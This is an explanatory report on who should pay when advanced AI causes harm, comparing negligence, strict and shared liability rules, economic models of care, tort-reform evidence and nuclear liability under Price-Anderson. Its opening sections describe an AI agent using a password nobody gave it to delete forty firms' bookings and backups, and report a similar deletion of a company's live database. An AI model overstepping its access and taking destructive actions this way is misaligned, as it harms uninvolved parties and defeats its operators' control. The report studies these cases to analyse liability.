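# Who should pay when advanced AI causes harm? Simple and shared liability rules, and the record of nuclear power, aviation, medicines and other high-risk industries

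## What does a liability regime have to decide?

A liability regime is the set of rules that determines who pays when an activity injures people or damages their property. Most of these rules belong to tort law, which covers harm that people and companies do to others, including people they have no contract with. A few hazardous industries, such as nuclear power, have special regimes. Lawmakers, insurers and legal scholars disagree over whether one identifiable party should pay for all the harm advanced AI causes, or whether several firms, their insurers and the state should share the cost.

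### An invented incident

A small software company sells warehouses an AI agent that manages deliveries. Unlike a plain chatbot, an agent can log into accounts, place orders and change files. The agent runs on a frontier model (a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time), and the software company rents access to that model from the large firm that trained it. One Friday, a warehouse manager sees no free unloading slots for Monday and tells the agent to clear some space, whatever it takes. The agent finds a password in an old shared folder, logs into the booking platform that the warehouse shares with forty trucking firms, and deletes their bookings for the week. The backups are stored on the same platform, so they are lost too. Trucks arrive with nowhere to unload, refrigerated food spoils, and the trucking firms lose a week's business. Their losses total $10 million.

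In AI policy, the large firm is called the developer, which trains the model. The software company is the deployer, which builds the model into a product or runs it in a business, and the manager is the user, who gives it tasks. Any of these three could have prevented the damage. The developer could have trained and tested the model to stop before using a password nobody had given it, the deployer could have required a person to approve every deletion, and the manager could have given it a narrower task. The platform could have prevented the damage too, by issuing passwords that open only one account and keeping its backups elsewhere. Even the truckers could have kept their own copies of the bookings.

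Something close to this happened in April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms. The founder said that those firms lost reservations. Mondaq's *The AI Didn’t Go Rogue. Guardrails Were Never There* attributes the loss to several ordinary lapses. The agent had found an access token meant for managing website domains, but the cloud provider's tokens gave access to everything. The provider asked for no confirmation before a deletion and stored backups beside the live data, and nobody had set up the agent to wait for human approval.

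Before anyone pays the forty truckers, the law needs answers to six questions:

1. Whom can the victims sue?
2. What must they prove?
3. If several parties are liable, how do they divide the loss?
4. Is there a maximum?
5. What insurance or fund stands behind whoever owes the money?
6. Who bears the rest?

### Whom to sue, and what to prove

The truckers cannot sue the agent. An AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot be a defendant or compensate anybody, as Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* The researchers asked 199 Americans, acting as mock jurors, to divide fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system, and then to divide it again without the AI system. In the first round, 36% put some fault on the AI system. When they had to reassign that fault, part of it went to the user or the victim instead of the deployer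 in 27% to 73% of cases, depending on the method of counting. Fault assigned to the victim reduces the victim's payout.

The truckers also don't need a contract with the parties they sue. A legal analysis in Lawfare points out that a company owes reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. The truckers could therefore sue up to four parties: the developer, the deployer, the platform and the warehouse. The warehouse is included because employers are usually liable for mistakes their staff make at work. A legislature can shorten the list by channeling, which directs all claims, or all cost, to one party, even if others contributed to the harm.

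The truckers would usually have to prove negligence, meaning that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) lists four elements of negligence: a duty to the victim, a breach of that duty, an injury that the law recognizes, and a causal link between the breach and the injury. The third element could be a problem for the truckers, because courts are less willing to hear negligence claims for purely economic loss such as missed revenue. The truckers therefore have a stronger claim for the spoiled food than for the lost week of business.

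Under strict liability, a defendant must pay for the harm it caused, however careful it was. The law professor Gabriel Weil gives the standard examples in *Your AI Breaks It?*, including a neighbor whose pet tiger bites off a hand and a blasting crew whose rubble hits a passer-by. The truckers would still have to show that the defendant's activity caused the damage, but they would not have to argue over what a careful software company would have done.

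American law treats product liability, the liability of makers and sellers for harm caused by a defective product, as strict because the victim need not show carelessness. But the victim must still show a defect, and when an AI agent has carried out a vague order badly, the argument over whether it was defective may closely resemble an argument over whether someone was careless. Bertolini (2025) makes a similar criticism of the European Union's 1985 product liability directive in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for the European Parliament. In his view, the directive's provisions reintroduced fault under the name of strict liability.

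A legislature can soften any of these tests with a safe harbor, which protects a firm from liability if it meets stated conditions. For instance, the deployer might not be liable to the truckers if it had passed an outside security audit.

### Dividing the loss

Suppose a court clears the platform and assigns 30% of the fault to the developer, 50% to the deployer and 20% to the warehouse. Suppose also that the deployer is a small firm with only $1 million in assets and insurance. Under several liability, each party owes the truckers only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the truckers can collect the whole $10 million from any one of the three. They would choose the developer, which would then have to recover the others' shares itself.

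| Who ends up bearing the $10 million | Several liability | Joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|
| Developer (30% of fault) | $3 million | $7 million |
| Deployer (50%, but has $1 million) | $1 million | $1 million |
| Warehouse (20%) | $2 million | $2 million |
| Truckers | $4 million | nothing |

The deployer is judgment-proof, meaning it cannot pay all the damages it owes. The threat of damages doesn't fully deter it, because it has nothing more to lose once its $1 million is gone. The choice between the two rules determines who bears the $4 million it cannot pay.

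Nguyen and colleagues give a far more lopsided example, a $100,000 injury in which the victim is 1% at fault, a rich defendant 1% and a poor one 98%. Joint and several liability lets the victim collect $99,000 from the rich defendant. Many American states have compromised, often by imposing full liability only on a defendant with more than half the fault. The victim's own 1% reduces the award by $1,000 under comparative negligence, but it bars the whole claim under the older rule of contributory negligence. Under that older rule, truckers who kept no copies of their bookings could recover nothing.

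A party that has paid more than its share has two ways to get money back. Contribution is its legal claim on the others for their shares. An indemnity is a promise, usually in a contract signed long before the accident, to bear another party's loss. Most developers and deployers are companies that can negotiate such terms, so a court's percentages may be a poor guide to who finally pays. But a firm can honor an indemnity only up to what the firm is worth, so the deployer's indemnity here is worth $1 million. There is a separate economics literature on which division of the loss gives each party the best reason to take care.

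### Caps, funds and the remainder

A liability cap is a legal maximum on what a party, or a whole industry, must pay for one event. Its terms matter as much as its amount. In 2020 the European Parliament proposed strict liability for operators of high-risk AI, with caps of €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage and certain other losses. Bertolini notes that the caps stayed the same however many people one malfunction hurt, and that victims would have had to split the money proportionally. Under a $1 million cap of that design, the forty truckers would get a tenth of what they lost.

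Even when liability is uncapped, victims can collect only what the liable party can pay, so most special regimes require financial backing, usually compulsory insurance. An industry can also pool its money through a retrospective premium, which every member owes after an accident at any one of them. If twenty developers each pledged $5 million on those terms, $100 million would be available after the first disaster. A no-fault fund pays victims who prove injury and cause, without requiring them to prove wrongdoing, so a claim to the fund can take the place of a lawsuit. All of these arrangements carry some moral hazard, meaning that people may take less care when someone else will bear part of the loss.

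By default, victims bear the losses that firms and private insurers don't cover. A government can change this by providing a backstop, public money that pays those losses. The International Law Commission's *2006 Draft Principles on the Allocation of Loss* (2006) set out several sources of compensation for damage that hazardous activities cause across borders. The operator is liable without proof of fault and must carry insurance or another financial guarantee. Where appropriate, an industry-wide fund comes next. If these sources fall short, the state where the activity took place should see that more money is available.

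### Simple for whom?

A simple rule makes one party pay, or applies one general test, without caps, pools or special funds. A shared regime divides a loss among several parties or layers of funding, using a formula set by law or contract. Regimes can also fall between these two, and a simple rule can still lead to a complicated case. Ordinary negligence law applies one general test, yet it could leave the truckers facing four defendants who spend years blaming one another.

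A regime can also be simple for the victim but complicated for everyone else. Bertolini wants one designated operator to compensate the victim in full, regardless of fault, and then recover what it can from other firms in the supply chain. The operator would normally be the last business that controlled the AI system before it harmed the victim. In the truckers' case, that is probably the warehouse, which would pay first and then seek reimbursement from the deployer and the developer.

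Bertolini thinks joint and several liability fails where AI makes causes uncertain, though it seems to offer victims the same convenience. He imagines a man with AI-controlled prosthetic arms who drives off the road and dies. The man may have steered badly, the prosthesis may have misread his nerve signals, or a technician may have serviced it poorly. If the man made a mistake, neither the manufacturer nor the technician is liable, so there is no liability to share. The law could hold each of them liable merely for having some control over the system, but then each would buy insurance against the whole risk, and the premiums would multiply. A single payer avoids both problems if it is solvent or insured, though a warehouse operator may not be.

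### Four measures of a good regime

The first measure is prevention, or whether the parties who can stop the harm have reason to do so. The second is compensation, or how much of their loss victims recover and how soon. The third is the cost of running the system, including lawyers, experts and administrators. The fourth is the effect on useful activity, since a harsh rule can drive worthwhile products off the market, while dangerous products can stay on sale if the rule is too lax.

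People who study liability weigh these differently. The Congressional Research Service lists compensation, deterrence and punishment among the purposes of tort law. Bertolini puts compensation, predictability and low litigation costs first, because he sees no evidence that product liability has made firms invest more in safety. He credits safety regulation and the fear of a bad reputation instead. The opposite view, that liability does deter harm, is common in the AI debate. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* presents the prospect of paying as possibly one of the strongest incentives to prevent harm. The choice of regime depends heavily on who is right about deterrence, and the record of other industries provides some evidence.

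The measures also conflict with each other. A cap on liability makes a risk easier to insure and may keep a useful firm in business, at the truckers' expense. A no-fault fund can pay quickly and cheaply, but it does little to prevent harm if careful and careless firms pay the same levy.

### Where AI strains the choices

Each of the six questions is harder to answer for AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, says it is uncertain whether existing liability law can deal adequately with AI harms (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Outsiders can seldom trace a harm to a particular design choice, partly because developers do not publish everything about how they manage risk. Responsibility is spread across model developers, application builders, deployers and users. Agents that work with little human oversight add to the uncertainty.

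Researchers often cannot explain how a given input led a model to a given output, which makes it hard to prove breach and causation. They also cannot put a reliable number on the chance of a particular failure, as engineers in mature safety-critical industries often must, so it is hard to set a cap or price an insurance policy. Bengio and colleagues point out that a small number of models underlie a great many applications, so one fault can surface in all of them. If the truckers' accident happened at a thousand warehouses in the same week, the bill would be $10 billion, and a developer that could easily have paid for one accident might be unable to pay for them all.

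Some lawyers think the difficulty of proof is overstated. In its commentary on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the law firm Hogan Lovells expects that uncertainty alone will rarely excuse a firm that fell short of ordinary care. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that courts don't always need to look inside the model, since the fact that a self-driving car ran a red light, for example, may be enough to infer fault. The same reasoning would help the truckers show that somebody was careless, because no careful business deletes forty strangers' bookings. A court would still have to divide liability for the $10 million between the firm that trained the model and the firm that let it delete records without asking.

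## How should liability be divided when several parties can prevent the same harm?

Economists think of liability as a price on accidents. A firm that has to pay for the harm it causes will spend on prevention until another dollar of care would save it less than a dollar in damages. This theory is much simpler when only one firm could have prevented the harm than when two could have.

### One firm

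Suppose a developer runs a 10% risk of causing $100 million of harm. Its expected harm, the probability multiplied by the loss, is $10 million. One round of testing costs $3 million and lowers the probability to 6%. A second round costs another $3 million but lowers it only to 5%. Spending on testing plus expected harm totals $10 million with no testing, $9 million with one round and $11 million with two, so the developer should pay for only one round. Steven Shavell (2005) writes the general problem in his survey of the field, *Liability for Accidents*, as choosing the spending on care, x, that minimizes x + p(x)h, where p(x) is the probability of an accident at that level of care and h is the harm.

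Under strict liability, the developer pays for both the care and the harm, so its bill is that same sum, and it buys one round of testing. Under negligence, a court sets the standard of care at one round. A developer that meets the standard spends $3 million and owes victims nothing, while one that skips the testing faces $10 million in expected damages, so the developer again buys one round. Shavell credits a 1973 paper by John Prather Brown with the result that both rules produce the right amount of care.

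A court needs more information under negligence than under strict liability, because it must determine the right level of care and what the firm did. The negligence standard leaves out precautions that a court can't observe, such as how attentively engineers read their test results. A strictly liable firm still has a reason to take them, because they reduce the damages it expects to pay.

*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) showed that the two rules also differ in how much of a risky activity they lead people to do. Under negligence, a driver who always takes due care owes nothing to the pedestrians he still occasionally hits, so he ignores the risk to them when deciding whether to drive. Under strict liability he would have to pay for their injuries, which gives him a reason to consider that risk. Similarly, if careful taxi drivers owe nothing for accidents, their fares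 don't cover the cost of the injuries, and people take too many rides.

Suppose each product the developer launches carries the risk described above, and one of them would earn $5 million before testing costs. Under negligence, the developer spends $3 million on testing and launches the product for a $2 million profit, although strangers bear $6 million of expected harm. Under strict liability, it would have to pay for that harm as well, bringing its expected costs to $9 million, so it drops the product.

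This argument for strict liability is weaker when the victims are customers who understand the risk. Diners who know how often restaurant food makes people ill will consider that when deciding whether to buy a meal. Victims also choose how much risk to expose themselves to. Strict liability compensates pedestrians who cross the road carefully, which leaves them no reason to walk less. Shavell proved that no liability rule based only on care and harm can lead both injurers and victims to choose the right level of activity, so the choice of rule depends on whose activity is more important to control. The truckers in the warehouse incident only used a booking platform, so they had little activity to cut back.

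### Two firms, one accident

Suppose a developer and a deployer can both reduce the same risk, which is again a 10% chance of $100 million in harm. Each firm can spend $3 million to cut the probability by 4 percentage points, whatever the other does. If both spend, the probability falls to 2%, and the total cost is $8 million: $6 million of care plus $2 million of expected harm. The total would be $9 million if only one firm spent and $10 million if neither did.

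Suppose the law makes the developer and the deployer strictly liable and splits damages equally between them. If the deployer spends $3 million on precautions, it reduces expected harm by $4 million, but half of that saving goes to the developer. The deployer would therefore spend $3 million to save $2 million. The developer faces the same costs and savings, so neither firm takes precautions.

A negligence rule leads both the developer and the deployer to spend on care. If only the deployer is careless, it pays for the whole loss. At a 6% probability of harm, it expects to pay $6 million in damages, compared with $3 million for care. If both firms are careless, each expects to pay $5 million, which is still more than care would cost.

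If the developer alone is strictly liable, only the developer will take care unless the two parties bargain. The developer spends $3 million on care because doing so saves it $4 million. The deployer owes nothing, so it has no reason to take care. But the deployer's care would save the developer another $4 million, so the developer can offer to pay it, say, $3.5 million to take care, and both gain. This applies Ronald Coase's argument that parties who can bargain at no cost will reach the efficient outcome whomever the law makes liable.

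| Rule | Who takes care | Care plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, split 50/50 | nobody | $10 million |
| Strict liability on the developer, no deal | developer | $9 million |
| Strict liability on the developer, which pays the deployer for care | both | $8 million |
| Negligence, with a lone careless firm liable for everything | both | $8 million |

The deal could easily fail because it creates only $1 million of gain. The firms will not make it if negotiating and checking the contract costs more than that. The developer must also be able to check that the deployer is taking the care it is paid to take. It could confirm that the deployer's software asks a person to approve each deletion, but it would struggle to confirm that the person reads the request. Bargaining could also lead both firms to take care under the 50/50 split, since together they would save $2 million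 by doing so. The advantage of a single payer is that the firms lose less if bargaining fails.

### Why no split works

A firm in this example will take care only if it bears at least 75% of the loss, because 75% of $4 million is $3 million. Two firms would therefore have to bear 150% of the loss between them. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, found that this problem arises generally in groups that share the proceeds of joint work. When nobody can observe individual effort, members free-ride, and the remedy is an incentive scheme in which payments to members need not add up to the proceeds.

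*Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) works through the proof. If output falls short and nobody knows who shirked, each member's pay has to fall by enough to deter that member from shirking. With five members, the cuts would have to total about five times the shortfall. But if the members divide what the team produces, their combined pay can fall only by the shortfall. Liability is the same problem with a loss in place of output. An equal split would have worked in the example if care had cost each firm less than $2 million, because the choice there was all or nothing. The theorem covers effort that people can vary by small amounts, where no set of shares adding up to 100% produces the efficient level.

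One solution is to make each firm pay the full $100 million, with half of the money going to the victims and half to the state. Each firm would then save $4 million by spending $3 million. Courts ordinarily make defendants pay for a loss only once, so the second payment would have to be something like a fine. A negligence rule avoids the problem by having the court examine what each firm did, which is the information missing in Holmstrom's teams.

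### The cheapest cost avoider

A popular shortcut is to put the whole loss on the "cheapest cost avoider" or "least-cost avoider", the party that could have prevented it most cheaply. Shavell traces this rule to early work by the legal scholar Guido Calabresi and points out that it implicitly assumes one party's precaution is enough to prevent the accident. That was roughly true in the warehouse incident, where either the developer or the deployer alone could have stopped the deletion, but it is false in the $100 million example, where the firms' costs are equal and both should spend.

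Even when the assumption holds, people can disagree about who the cheapest avoider is. A US Senate bill would have made AI providers liable for users' breaches of securities law unless the providers took reasonable preventive steps. In The Regulatory Review's *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users’ Securities Violations*, Jack Solowey of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that a brokerage with its own compliance team can avoid a violation more cheaply than the firm that trained a general model. Solowey adds that even a lone investor can buy legal advice on one known plan, while the provider would have to guard against every possible violation. Solowey grants that having one clearly liable party would lower the legal system's costs, but thinks the worse incentives would outweigh the saving.

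That seems right for harms that depend on the user's own line of business, but it is less convincing for a fault in the model itself. If a thousand deployers would each have to spend $10,000 to work around a fault that the developer could remove for $3 million, the developer could prevent the harm for $7 million less.

The way firms' precautions interact can also lead them to take too much care or too little. *Shared Liability and Excessive Care*, by Guttel, Procaccia and Winter, gives the example of two factories beside a lake. A filter would cost each factory 6, and contamination would cause damage of 10. If one filter is enough to protect the lake, one factory should install it, but each would rather risk paying half the damage, 5, than spend 6.

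Suppose instead that the lake is safe only if both factories install filters. The two filters would cost 12 and prevent a loss of 10, so neither factory should install one. But if one factory does, the other becomes the sole polluter and owes the full 10, so it would rather spend 6 on a filter. The factories may therefore both install filters because each fears the other will. Changing the formula for dividing damages doesn't solve this, because a factory with a filter no longer shares in the damages. Guttel and colleagues suggest a defense for a firm whose precaution became worthwhile only because others took excessive care.

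### When the liable firm cannot pay

The analysis so far assumes that the liable firm can pay for the harm. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) models injurers whose assets are smaller than the harm they may cause. Suppose a developer with $25 million and no insurance is strictly liable. An accident can cost it at most $25 million, so spending $3 million on care to cut the probability of an accident by 4 percentage points would reduce its expected liability by only $1 million. It would need $75 million in assets to break even, so it will not spend the money. It also has no reason to pay the deployer to take care, so the two would not make the bargain that made a single payer attractive.

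Negligence gives a developer with limited assets a somewhat stronger incentive to take care than strict liability does. A careless developer with $50 million in assets faces $5 million in expected damages, and it can avoid all of them by spending $3 million on care. Under strict liability, the same spending would reduce its expected damages by only $2 million, because it would still owe damages for accidents that happened despite its care. In this example, the incentive under negligence becomes too weak only when the firm's assets fall below $30 million. As before, the advantage depends on a court being able to tell whether the firm took care.

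A legal cap has the same effect on incentives as a shortage of money. If the law limited damages to $25 million, a strictly liable developer with billions in the bank would also save only $1 million in expected damages by spending $3 million on care. But according to *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution*, poor firms can take too much care when care reduces the chance of an accident, though never when it reduces only the size of the harm.

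Compulsory insurance is the usual remedy for insolvency. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that it tends to improve care when insurers can observe what their customers do and to reduce it when they cannot. With $100 million of cover, an insurer that could verify the testing might charge a careful developer $6 million and a careless one $10 million, so testing would again save the developer the full $4 million. An insurer that could not verify it would charge both the same, and the developer would save nothing by testing. Lawmakers can instead require firms to hold a minimum amount of assets, but that may keep small firms out of worthwhile activities.

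### Joint and several liability or several liability

The negligence result for two firms relied on a lone careless firm paying the whole loss, which joint and several liability guarantees. *Joint and Multiple Tortfeasors* (Landes and Posner, 1980) uses this to argue that the old common-law rule for tortfeasors (those who commit a wrong and owe damages for it) is efficient. If the court can observe how much care each party takes and everyone knows the standard, each party does best by meeting it.

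The law professors Kornhauser and Revesz (1989), in *Sharing Damages Among Multiple Tortfeasors*, found that several of the rules courts use to divide damages are inefficient. Their later summary, *Joint Tortfeasors* (1998), explains the results with two firms that dump waste in one landfill. Under negligence with several liability, a careless firm pays only in proportion to its waste, and the victim cannot recover the rest from a firm that met the standard of care. In the AI example, a careless deployer with a half share would pay for only $2 million of the $4 million in expected harm that its carelessness adds, so it would not spend the $3 million on care. A court could close this gap by dividing damages by fault and giving the careful firm no share.

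If the firms are strictly liable and can all pay, they take the same care under joint and several liability as under several-only liability. The victim recovers in full under both rules, and under joint and several liability a firm that pays more than its share can recover the excess from the other through contribution. The firms dump too much under both rules, because each pays for part of the extra damage caused by the other's waste.

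The two rules also create different incentives when one party is insolvent, and neither is always better. Suppose one dumper has no money and the other has $60 million. The eventual clean-up will cost $80 million if the second firm limits its dumping and $100 million if it does not. Under joint and several liability, that firm loses its entire $60 million either way, so it gains nothing from restraint. Kornhauser and Revesz call this a "domino" effect, because one firm's insolvency leads the other to behave as if it were insolvent too. Under several liability with a half share, the second firm would owe $40 million or $50 million, so restraint would save it $10 million. Joint and several liability is better if the second firm can pay the whole bill, because it then takes all the damage into account. If the second firm is nearly as poor as the first, neither rule gives it enough reason to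 limit its dumping.

For AI, the effect of joint and several liability therefore depends mainly on the developer's wealth relative to the harm. A developer that could comfortably pay for a small deployer's accident has a strong reason to supervise that deployer. But if the potential harm is a catastrophe far beyond its means, the developer may neglect precautions that could still help.

### Evidence from childbirth

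According to Guttel and colleagues, nearly 40 American states have amended their rules on multiple defendants, mostly by replacing joint and several liability with several liability. Economists can measure the effects of these changes. The best-known study is *First Do No Harm* (Currie and MacLeod, 2006 working paper; final version 2008). It looks at childbirth, where a doctor, nurses and a hospital can all prevent the same injury.

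Currie and MacLeod took a 10% sample of birth records from 1989 to 2001 in the states that changed their laws. They compared outcomes within the same counties before and after each change, adjusting for nationwide shifts, each state's own trend, and mothers' age, education and other characteristics. The reforms of interest allowed full liability only for defendants with at least half the blame. The study also covered caps on damages for pain and suffering. Courts struck down some reforms, so the researchers could observe changes in both directions.

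They predicted that the two kinds of reform would have opposite effects. Limits on joint and several liability tie doctors' legal risk more closely to their own work, which should encourage care. Caps reduce that risk, which should discourage it. Doctors' fees for cesarean sections were also roughly double those for normal deliveries, so less fear of lawsuits could lead to more cesareans.

| Estimated change in the rate of | After limits on joint and several liability | After damage caps |
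|---|---|---|
| Cesarean sections | down about 7% | up about 5% |
| Preventable complications of labor | down about 13% | up about 6% |

Complications that staff could not have prevented, such as a breech position, did not change. This is a useful check, because a general improvement in mothers' health would probably have reduced those too. Newborns' scores on a standard health test did not change either. The caps averaged about $474,000, and Currie and MacLeod estimated that a cap of $1.6 million or more would have had a negligible effect on cesareans.

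The cesarean result has not held up well. Cano-Urbina and Montanera (2017), in *Do tort reforms impact the incidence of birth by cesarean section*, repeated the analysis and found that the result depended on an unstated assumption about births with no recorded method of delivery. Among the 98.4% of births with a confirmed method, the reforms had no statistically significant effect on cesareans. The complications result is a separate estimate and is more relevant to accident prevention.

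Some evidence from outside medicine supports it. *Accidental Death and the Rule of Joint and Several Liability* (Carvell, Currie and MacLeod, 2009) examined US death certificates from 1981 to 2004, excluding car crashes and illegal drug overdoses. Accidental deaths fell after states limited joint and several liability, mainly among young children and the elderly, and the effect grew over time. An earlier study by Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd had found no significant effect. Carvell and colleagues attribute the difference mostly to having treated overdoses separately, because they seldom lead to lawsuits, and to having accounted for state trends.

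These findings count against the view that making the richest defendant pay for everything always produces the most care. But they are weak evidence about AI firms, because a developer facing damages larger than its assets is in a very different position from the American obstetricians studied. The obstetricians rarely paid damages beyond their insurance, and their premiums did not depend on their individual records. Currie and MacLeod think they responded to the time, stress and damage to reputation that a lawsuit brings.

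### What the models assume away

The proofs require courts to get the standard of care right. According to Shavell's survey, firms tend to take extra care when they can't predict how a court will judge them. If the court's mistake is predictable, its effect depends on its size. Suppose a court wrongly demanded $8 million of testing from the lone developer described at the start. The developer would comply, because the alternative is $3 million of sensible testing plus $6 million in expected damages, or $9 million in total. If the court demanded $12 million, the developer would ignore the standard, do the sensible testing and pay for any accidents.

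Courts also have to decide who caused the harm. Under the traditional test, a defendant is liable only if it more likely than not caused the harm. If a harmful output is equally likely to have come from any of three developers' models, each developer has a one-in-three chance of being responsible, so none of them pays. Some courts have instead held defendants liable in proportion to the probability that they caused the harm, which would make each developer pay a third of the damages.

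By several estimates, lawsuits cost at least as much as victims receive, and victims decide whether to sue based on what they themselves stand to gain. In Shavell's example, an injurer is certain to cause a $100 loss unless it spends $1, which would almost eliminate the risk. If suing costs $200, no victim will sue, so the injurer will not spend the dollar. In other cases, suits may add costs without making people more careful, as when drivers already take care because they fear being hurt themselves. Strict liability tends to bring more claims than negligence but makes each one cheaper to resolve.

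Joint and several liability can discourage or encourage settlement, depending on whether the outcomes against the defendants are linked. Kornhauser and Revesz consider a $100 claim against two equally responsible defendants, with a 50% chance of winning against each. If the two outcomes are independent, the victim expects $75 from a trial, because either defendant who loses can be made to pay the full amount. The victim would expect $50 under several liability. In this case, joint and several liability discourages settlement. If the victim will either beat both defendants or lose to both, it encourages settlement as long as litigation costs are low.

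The assumption that somebody knows the risk is the hardest to accept for frontier AI. Trout (2025) notes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* that the efficiency proofs assume rational, fully informed firms, and argues that AI companies fall short of that ideal because of overconfident founders and a race for market share. Suppose a developer believes that $3 million of testing would remove one percentage point of risk, when it would remove four. The developer expects testing to save only $1 million in liability, so it does not test, even if it is solvent and strictly liable for the whole loss. A negligence rule would correct the mistake only if courts understood the risk better than the developer did, and the developer knew that they would.

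## How is liability arranged in nuclear power, and how has it worked?

In the 1950s nobody could say how likely a reactor accident was, and American insurers offered cover for only a fraction of what a bad one might cost. Electric utilities and reactor makers were unwilling to build on those terms. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which caps what the nuclear industry can owe for an accident and requires the industry to have money ready up to the cap. Congress wanted both to provide funds for victims and to encourage private companies to enter the business, according to *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The Act is probably the best-known shared liability regime in any industry, and some scholars want to copy it for AI catastrophes.

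### The American layers

The owner of a large reactor must first buy the most liability insurance that private insurers will sell, which is now $500 million per site. The limit was $450 million until January 2024, according to the American Nuclear Society. Only one pool of insurers, American Nuclear Insurers, writes these policies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the average 2025 premium for a site with one reactor at about $1.1 million.

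If an accident uses up the $500 million, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme split the remaining damage equally by paying retrospective premiums of up to about $158 million per reactor. They can also owe a 5% surcharge if those premiums look insufficient. The first $500 million, the premiums and the surcharge total about $16.3 billion, which is the cap on the industry's liability for one accident, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). No owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year.

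If damages exceed the cap, Congress decides whether to provide more compensation. The Act sets out a procedure for this decision, but it does not guarantee any further compensation or specify where the money would come from.

Suppose an accident at a plant with one reactor does $6 billion of damage to the surrounding area. American Nuclear Insurers pays the first $500 million. The owners of 95 reactors share the other $5.5 billion, paying $57.9 million per reactor over three years because their yearly payments are capped. An accident that did $25 billion of damage would exhaust the scheme's funds.

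| Who pays | $6 billion accident | $25 billion accident |
|---|---|---|
| The site's insurers | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Owners of the 95 reactors | $5.5 billion | $15.0 billion |
| The same owners, through the surcharge | nothing | $0.8 billion |
| Congress, or the victims | nothing | $8.7 billion |

In the larger accident, a yearly limit on payments means that owners would take about seven years to pay their $165.9 million per reactor, and the pool would take in only about $2.3 billion a year. The limit protects owners from a sudden bill, but the Congressional Research Service notes that it could slow payments to victims. A federal court must also approve a plan for ranking claims before more than 15% of the funds are paid out.

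In the $6 billion accident, the owner of the failed reactor pays $57.9 million, the same as the owner of every other reactor and just under 1% of the damage. An equal split between two firms can already leave both with too little reason to take care, and here the split is among 95 reactors. The owner would also lose the reactor, and that loss may be a stronger deterrent than anything in the Act.

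The size of the cap depends on how many reactors there are and how the law counts them. Owners closed thirteen American reactors between 2013 and April 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026), and each reactor that leaves the scheme lowers the cap by up to $165.9 million. Three of the closed reactors may restart within four years. A plant with six 120-megawatt modules counts as one reactor, so its owner would owe one premium instead of six. Owners of reactors under 100 megawatts owe no retrospective premium. NuScale designed a plant with six 77-megawatt reactors that would need at most $74 million of liability insurance. The federal government would pay damages above that, up to a total of $560 million.

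### Whom neighbors can sue

A faulty valve or a careless operator can cause a reactor accident. In the United States, people living nearby can sue the valve maker, the engineers who designed the plant and the utility that runs it. The utility's insurance and the industry pool pay the damages no matter which party loses in court, an arrangement lawyers call economic channeling.

Most other countries with nuclear power use legal channeling, which bars victims from suing anyone except the operator. Two treaties, the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963, spread this rule. The operator is strictly liable and must carry insurance, but national law usually caps its liability. Since 2022 the updated Paris Convention has required that cap to be at least €700 million.

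The valve maker pays victims nothing under either system, but in America it may still have to defend itself in court. This can worry companies only distantly connected to the plant. Japan agreed in 2026 to help finance $40 billion of small reactors in Tennessee and Alabama, and its lenders then asked whether they could be liable for a meltdown. US officials told them they would not be, but had not put the promise in legal terms, according to nuclear-news' *US and Japan clash over meltdown liability in $40bn nuclear power deal* (2026), which reposts a Financial Times report. A law barring claims against lenders would probably reassure a bank more than a pool that pays after somebody sues it.

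Under Price-Anderson, the law of the state where the accident happens mostly determines what victims have to prove. The exception is an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", the Act's term for a severe release of radiation that does substantial harm off the site. If the NRC declares one, operators must waive most of their legal defenses. For example, they cannot argue that they took reasonable care or that the victim was partly to blame. This comes close to strict liability, but the NRC has never made such a declaration.

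For smaller releases, courts disagree about whether a company that met federal radiation limits can still be found negligent. Two sisters in Missouri sued over radioactive material stored near them, and the federal appeals court there held that they could rely on state negligence law even if the companies had met those limits. National Law Review's *Supreme Court Leaves Door Open to State-Law-Based Tort Liability for Nuclear Licensees* (2026) counts three appeals courts that disagree, and Mondaq's *Supreme Court Leaves Price-Anderson Act Split In Place* counts five. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in May 2026, although the government had argued that the Missouri ruling was wrong. A company that follows the federal rules is therefore safe from such a suit in Pennsylvania but not in Missouri.

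The NRC's authority to bring new reactors into the Price-Anderson Act's liability scheme has to be renewed from time to time. In 2024 Congress extended it by 40 years, to the end of 2065. Reactors already in the scheme keep their protection for as long as they operate.

### Three Mile Island

Price-Anderson's main test came in March 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Insurance money was already available to pregnant women and families with young children when the governor advised them to leave the area. Adjusters advanced cash for living expenses and asked for any unused money back, and recipients returned several thousand dollars. The insurers also reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages, and later settled a class action over residents' economic losses.

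Claims and legal costs came to about $71 million, roughly half of the $140 million then available in the first layer. No accident has cost enough to trigger the retrospective premiums.

The illness claims took much longer to resolve. About 2,000 residents sued over illnesses they blamed on radiation. Federal courts dismissed the cases because the residents could not show that they had received harmful doses, and the last litigation ended in 2003. The NRC had declined to call the accident an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, so the operator's defenses were not waived, but a waiver would not have helped the residents because the dispute was over causation.

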